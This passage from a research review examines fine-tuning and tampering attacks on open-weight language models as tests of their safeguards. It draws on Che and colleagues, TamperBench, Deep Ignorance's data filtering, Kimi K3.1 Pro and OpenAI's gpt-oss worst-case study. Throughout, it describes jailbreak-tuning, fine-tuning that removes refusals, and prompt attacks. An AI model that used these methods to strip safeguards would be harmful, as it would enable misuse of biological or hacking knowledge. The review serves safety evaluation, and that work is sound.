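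Fine-tuning's failure to exceed Cascade matters more, because here a strong prompt attack closed the margin that fine-tuning had over weaker ones. The result also fits poorly with Casper's later claim that fine-tuning draws out harmful capabilities at least as well as any other method. Che and colleagues attribute it to Cascade being a leading attack that uses several turns, while the tampered models faced only one. If that is the reason, evaluators could get a cautious estimate again by fine-tuning a model and then holding the same long conversation with it, though they would then be using tampering along with the best available prompts rather than in place of them.

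### One family of models

Che and colleagues list using a single base model as a limitation. They say it let them go into more depth, but other models may behave differently. Sharing a base model probably makes the results look more regular than they otherwise would, because the suppressed knowledge started out in the same place in every model.

Research on unrelated models is mixed on whether vulnerability follows a simple pattern. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, ran 30 prompt attacks on ten models from several developers and found that which attacks work depends heavily on the model. But Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, found a good deal of regularity in the vulnerability of 82 models from 24 providers. They sent every model the same prompts, converted the replies to numbers,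 and placed models with similar replies close together on an eight-dimensional map. A model's neighbours on the map helped predict how often attacks would succeed against it, even when the map was made using harmless prompts.

Helm and colleagues could pick out the most vulnerable quarter of models with 50 prompts instead of 2,622, scoring 0.94 on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.25. With 50 prompts, most of the accuracy came from counting how many had succeeded, and the map helped most when there were five or fewer. They did not tamper with any model, so their work can't confirm the link between tampering and prompts. It does show how much an evaluator can learn from prompts alone, at least about a model's average vulnerability to known attacks. In the experiments on Llama 3, tampering added nothing to that kind of prediction.

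### When a closed model fails the test

A closed model can fail a tampering test and still be safe behind its interface, especially if the company filters prompts and replies. The experiments can't show whether the best RR model's failure was a false alarm of this kind, because an undiscovered prompt might have the same effect as fine-tuning.

A failed tampering test is also weak evidence because failure was so common. Tampering recovered more than 30 points from every unlearned model that remained usable, whether prompts had recovered 1 point or 14. If models fail regardless of how well they withstand prompts, a model's failure should hardly change anyone's opinion of it. Che and colleagues claim only that evaluators can infer the "potential existence" of weaknesses that prompt tests may miss.

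Passing would be more informative than failing, and Casper's proposal for a safety case depends only on models that pass. If few models resist fine-tuning, and those that do also withstand prompts, a company could reasonably cite a pass as evidence of safety. But among the best models from each unlearning method, only TAR's came close to passing, and it could barely write a coherent answer. Che and her co-authors therefore had no usable model to test whether models that resist fine-tuning also resist new prompts.

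## What later work found about safeguards that survive tampering

Che and her co-authors tried only eight unlearning methods on one fairly small model, so another method might have produced a usable model that withstood fine-tuning. But all eight are meant to suppress knowledge that the model already has, and that may be why they failed. Later work mostly supports this explanation. A much broader test of defences gave equally poor results, while models trained on data that excluded hazardous material resisted tampering for far longer.

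### Twenty-one models and a limit on damage

The broader test is *TamperBench*, which covers 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Casper co-wrote the paper, which takes its definition of tampering from Che's. Five of the models are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences, among them RR, TAR and latent adversarial training. The researchers studied only refusal, measuring whether a tampered model complied with harmful requests, not whether it had regained lost knowledge.

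Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model. Two use harmless data, three use harmful examples, and three use "jailbreak-tuning", in which the harmful examples also contain a trick borrowed from prompt attacks, such as wording that makes the model's objectives conflict. The ninth attack alters the embeddings. An automated search tried 40 sets of training settings for each pairing of model and attack. Che and colleagues had used nine fixed sets on their unlearned models, and a defence that happened to withstand those nine could have looked stronger than it was.

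An automated grader scored replies from 0 to 1 for whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The researchers then discarded every setting that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, by more than a tenth, and kept the most harmful of the rest. Without this limit, the search can select a model that complies with every request but can answer few questions correctly. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for maximum harm without the limit, its MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%. Che's team needed such a limit less, because a broken model can't answer biology questions correctly.

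All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their most effective attacks. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger size did not protect models either. In a smaller trial, LoRA on 64 harmful examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion-weight version.

Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. Its average of 0.84 was only slightly higher than ordinary full fine-tuning's 0.82, but the result gives some support to the idea that evaluators should combine tampering with prompt attacks.

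The researchers also applied each of seven defences to three models and attacked the defended models. Four of the defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) made almost no difference, leaving the average score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The model that TAR's inventors had published did a little better, with a worst score 0.12 below the undefended model's, but it scored 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. This agrees with what Che and colleagues found.

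The results for CTRL and T-Vaccine show a weakness in the measure. On the Llama models, these defences reduced MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, about what guessing would score, since most questions on that test offer ten answers. The average harm score under malicious attacks still stayed at 0.70 or more. The limit on damage is apparently measured from each defended model's own starting score, so it can't exclude a model that the defence itself has badly damaged. Part of the drop may come from answers in the wrong format, as it did for TAR, but a harm score of 0.70 from a model with such low MMLU-Pro scores is poor evidence of danger.

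Defences did better against a weaker attacker, who was limited to 64 training steps on data that was 2% harmful. After the researchers tuned Booster's settings, it reduced this attacker's score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. No tuned defence got the score below 0.82 against full-strength LoRA. The weaker attack is like a customer hiding a few harmful examples in data for a company's fine-tuning service, so such defences may have some use for closed models, though people who download a model face no such limits.

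### Leaving the knowledge out

Unlearning has to find and erase knowledge that training has spread across billions of weights, and the recovery experiments of 2024 and 2025 suggest that it usually blocks access to that knowledge instead. If a developer removes the hazardous documents before training, the model should have no such knowledge to recover. An attacker then has to teach it the subject, which takes good material and much more training. Siddiqui and colleagues found this behavior in the image classifiers they used for comparison, which had not been trained on the images in question.

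O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this on language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using the full data for some models and filtered versions for others. Three of Che's co-authors (Casper, Kirk and Gal) took part, and the team adapted its attack on activations from her paper. The team also chose RR, which it calls circuit breaking, as the main method to compare with filtering because Che and colleagues had found RR the strongest.

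The filter begins with a list of suspicious terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 biology papers. Any document with at least two of these terms goes to a small classifier, which decides whether to discard it. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every document the list flagged, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. The two-stage version used less than 1% of the computing that went into training. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

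They then fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still had little of the hazardous knowledge, and they resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Che's longest fine-tuning runs on unlearned models lasted 50 steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid RR.

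The filter's list of terms came from the collection that goes with WMDP-Bio, so the team knew quite precisely what the test would cover. Developers may not have that advantage, and a developer who has to guess which facts are dangerous will probably miss some.

O'Brien and colleagues also found a flaw in WMDP-Bio. Someone who knows no biology can score 46% by always picking the longest answer. The researchers therefore used a subset of questions that other models couldn't guess from the options alone, and a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. In the 2025 recoveries, the usable models reached between 57% and 71% after tampering, which is more than this trick can explain. The single training step that added 25 points is weaker evidence, because a gain of that size takes a model from guessing to about 50%, and some of it could have come from learning the trick.

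Filtered models also give a first indication of whether models that resist fine-tuning resist prompt attacks too. They did better than unfiltered models against both prompt attacks the team tried. RR, which fine-tuning easily defeats, beat filtering when the attacker put sixteen worked examples in the prompt, but filtering beat RR on average against a version of GCG. Resistance to fine-tuning therefore did not reliably predict which defence would do better against prompt attacks. Some of the gap may reflect test-taking technique, since filtering held up better on the version of the test without visible answer options.

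### What filtering does not stop

A model can use facts it never learned if they are in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary. Filtered models did well when they had the summary. Adding RR to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right paper could also read it without the model. However, a model could still explain a difficult paper to a novice.

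Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Other teams had removed toxic and harmful text from training data and found their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a willingness to insult people or comply with a bad request does not depend on any particular fact.

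Resistance to 10,000 steps is impressive compared with other defences, but less so in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues hope that attackers will instead struggle to get the data. They say that building the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. That difficulty would deter a lone amateur more than a state, and it would disappear once somebody published a suitable collection.

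### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has since tried something similar to limit hacking. When it announced its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cybersecurity data from the training corpus and from the environments used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, better than its predecessor but below the 90.5% scored by a version without these precautions, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters.

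There are reasons to doubt that the reduction would survive fine-tuning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it presumably inherited what K3 had learned about hacking. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data before their models had learned anything. Hacking also relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted the model to keep. And an attacker can avoid the precautions by starting from K3, which is open-weight too.

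Nobody seems to have published a fine-tuning test of K3.1 Pro by early December 2026, about a month after its weights came out. The version that scored 90.5% would be a good comparison for such a test. If brief fine-tuning on harmless code or a few hacking exercises brought the released model most of the way to that score, it would mean the precautions had mainly hidden the skill.

### OpenAI's test before releasing gpt-oss

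When OpenAI prepared to publish its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers studied how dangerous an expert could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, good data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools.

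They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without much harm to its abilities. For biology, they then trained it, with access to a web browser, on several collections of expert material, including the WMDP questions that Che's team had used as a test. They also had another model insert errors into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they trained it on 264 exercises from security competitions.

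This test is broader than looking for suppressed knowledge. Wallace and colleagues did not need to separate what fine-tuning revived from what it added. They cite Che's paper once, among several on disabling refusals, and the two papers have no authors in common. They also write that they found little earlier work on open-weight releases to build on, so they seem to have developed their method largely independently.

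Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with existing open models. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two were about level. Among open models, gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, but usually by a small margin, and on most tests some existing open model came close to the version that OpenAI planned to release.

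Fine-tuning did little to improve the model's hacking. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and the model solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Its failures were mostly in general skills, such as managing time and using tools, which its earlier training was already meant to improve.

Wallace and colleagues write that these results "contributed to our decision to release the model", and they describe the added risk as small. OpenAI was judging its own product by its own threshold, but some of the choices weakened the case for release. For example, the researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. They acknowledge that their training data was limited and their software tools simple, which could have hidden risk. They also warn that if each new model is compared only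 with the last, small increases in risk could add up to a dangerous one.

The study also gives reason for caution about filtering. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model whose biology data had not been halved. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn a subject from half the text. But it suggests that a developer's claim to have reduced the hazardous data means little without a test of the finished model.

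### Fine-tuning in the EU's Code of Practice

OpenAI ran its test by choice, but the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a more formal reason to run such tests. Its rules for the most advanced models, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require signatories to use at least state-of-the-art techniques for bringing out a model's capabilities, and Appendix 3.2 lists fine-tuning as an example. Signatories must also be at least as able to bring out those capabilities as likely misusers are. A developer who tested only with prompts would have trouble meeting that standard for an open-weight model, but would have more room to argue that prompts are enough for a closed one.

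Under Appendix 3.3, developers must test safeguards under adversarial pressure, "e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking", so they can choose between the two. Appendix 3.4 entitles evaluators to adequate access, including the model's activations where appropriate and the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator with that version can measure what the model can do without first breaking its refusals, and would need tampering mainly to test whether the safeguards hold.

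The appendices on evaluation cite no research, so it is unclear whether Che's preprint, published earlier that year, influenced them. The European Commission calls the Code a voluntary tool, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, the law behind it. The Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules on these models was due to begin only on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).
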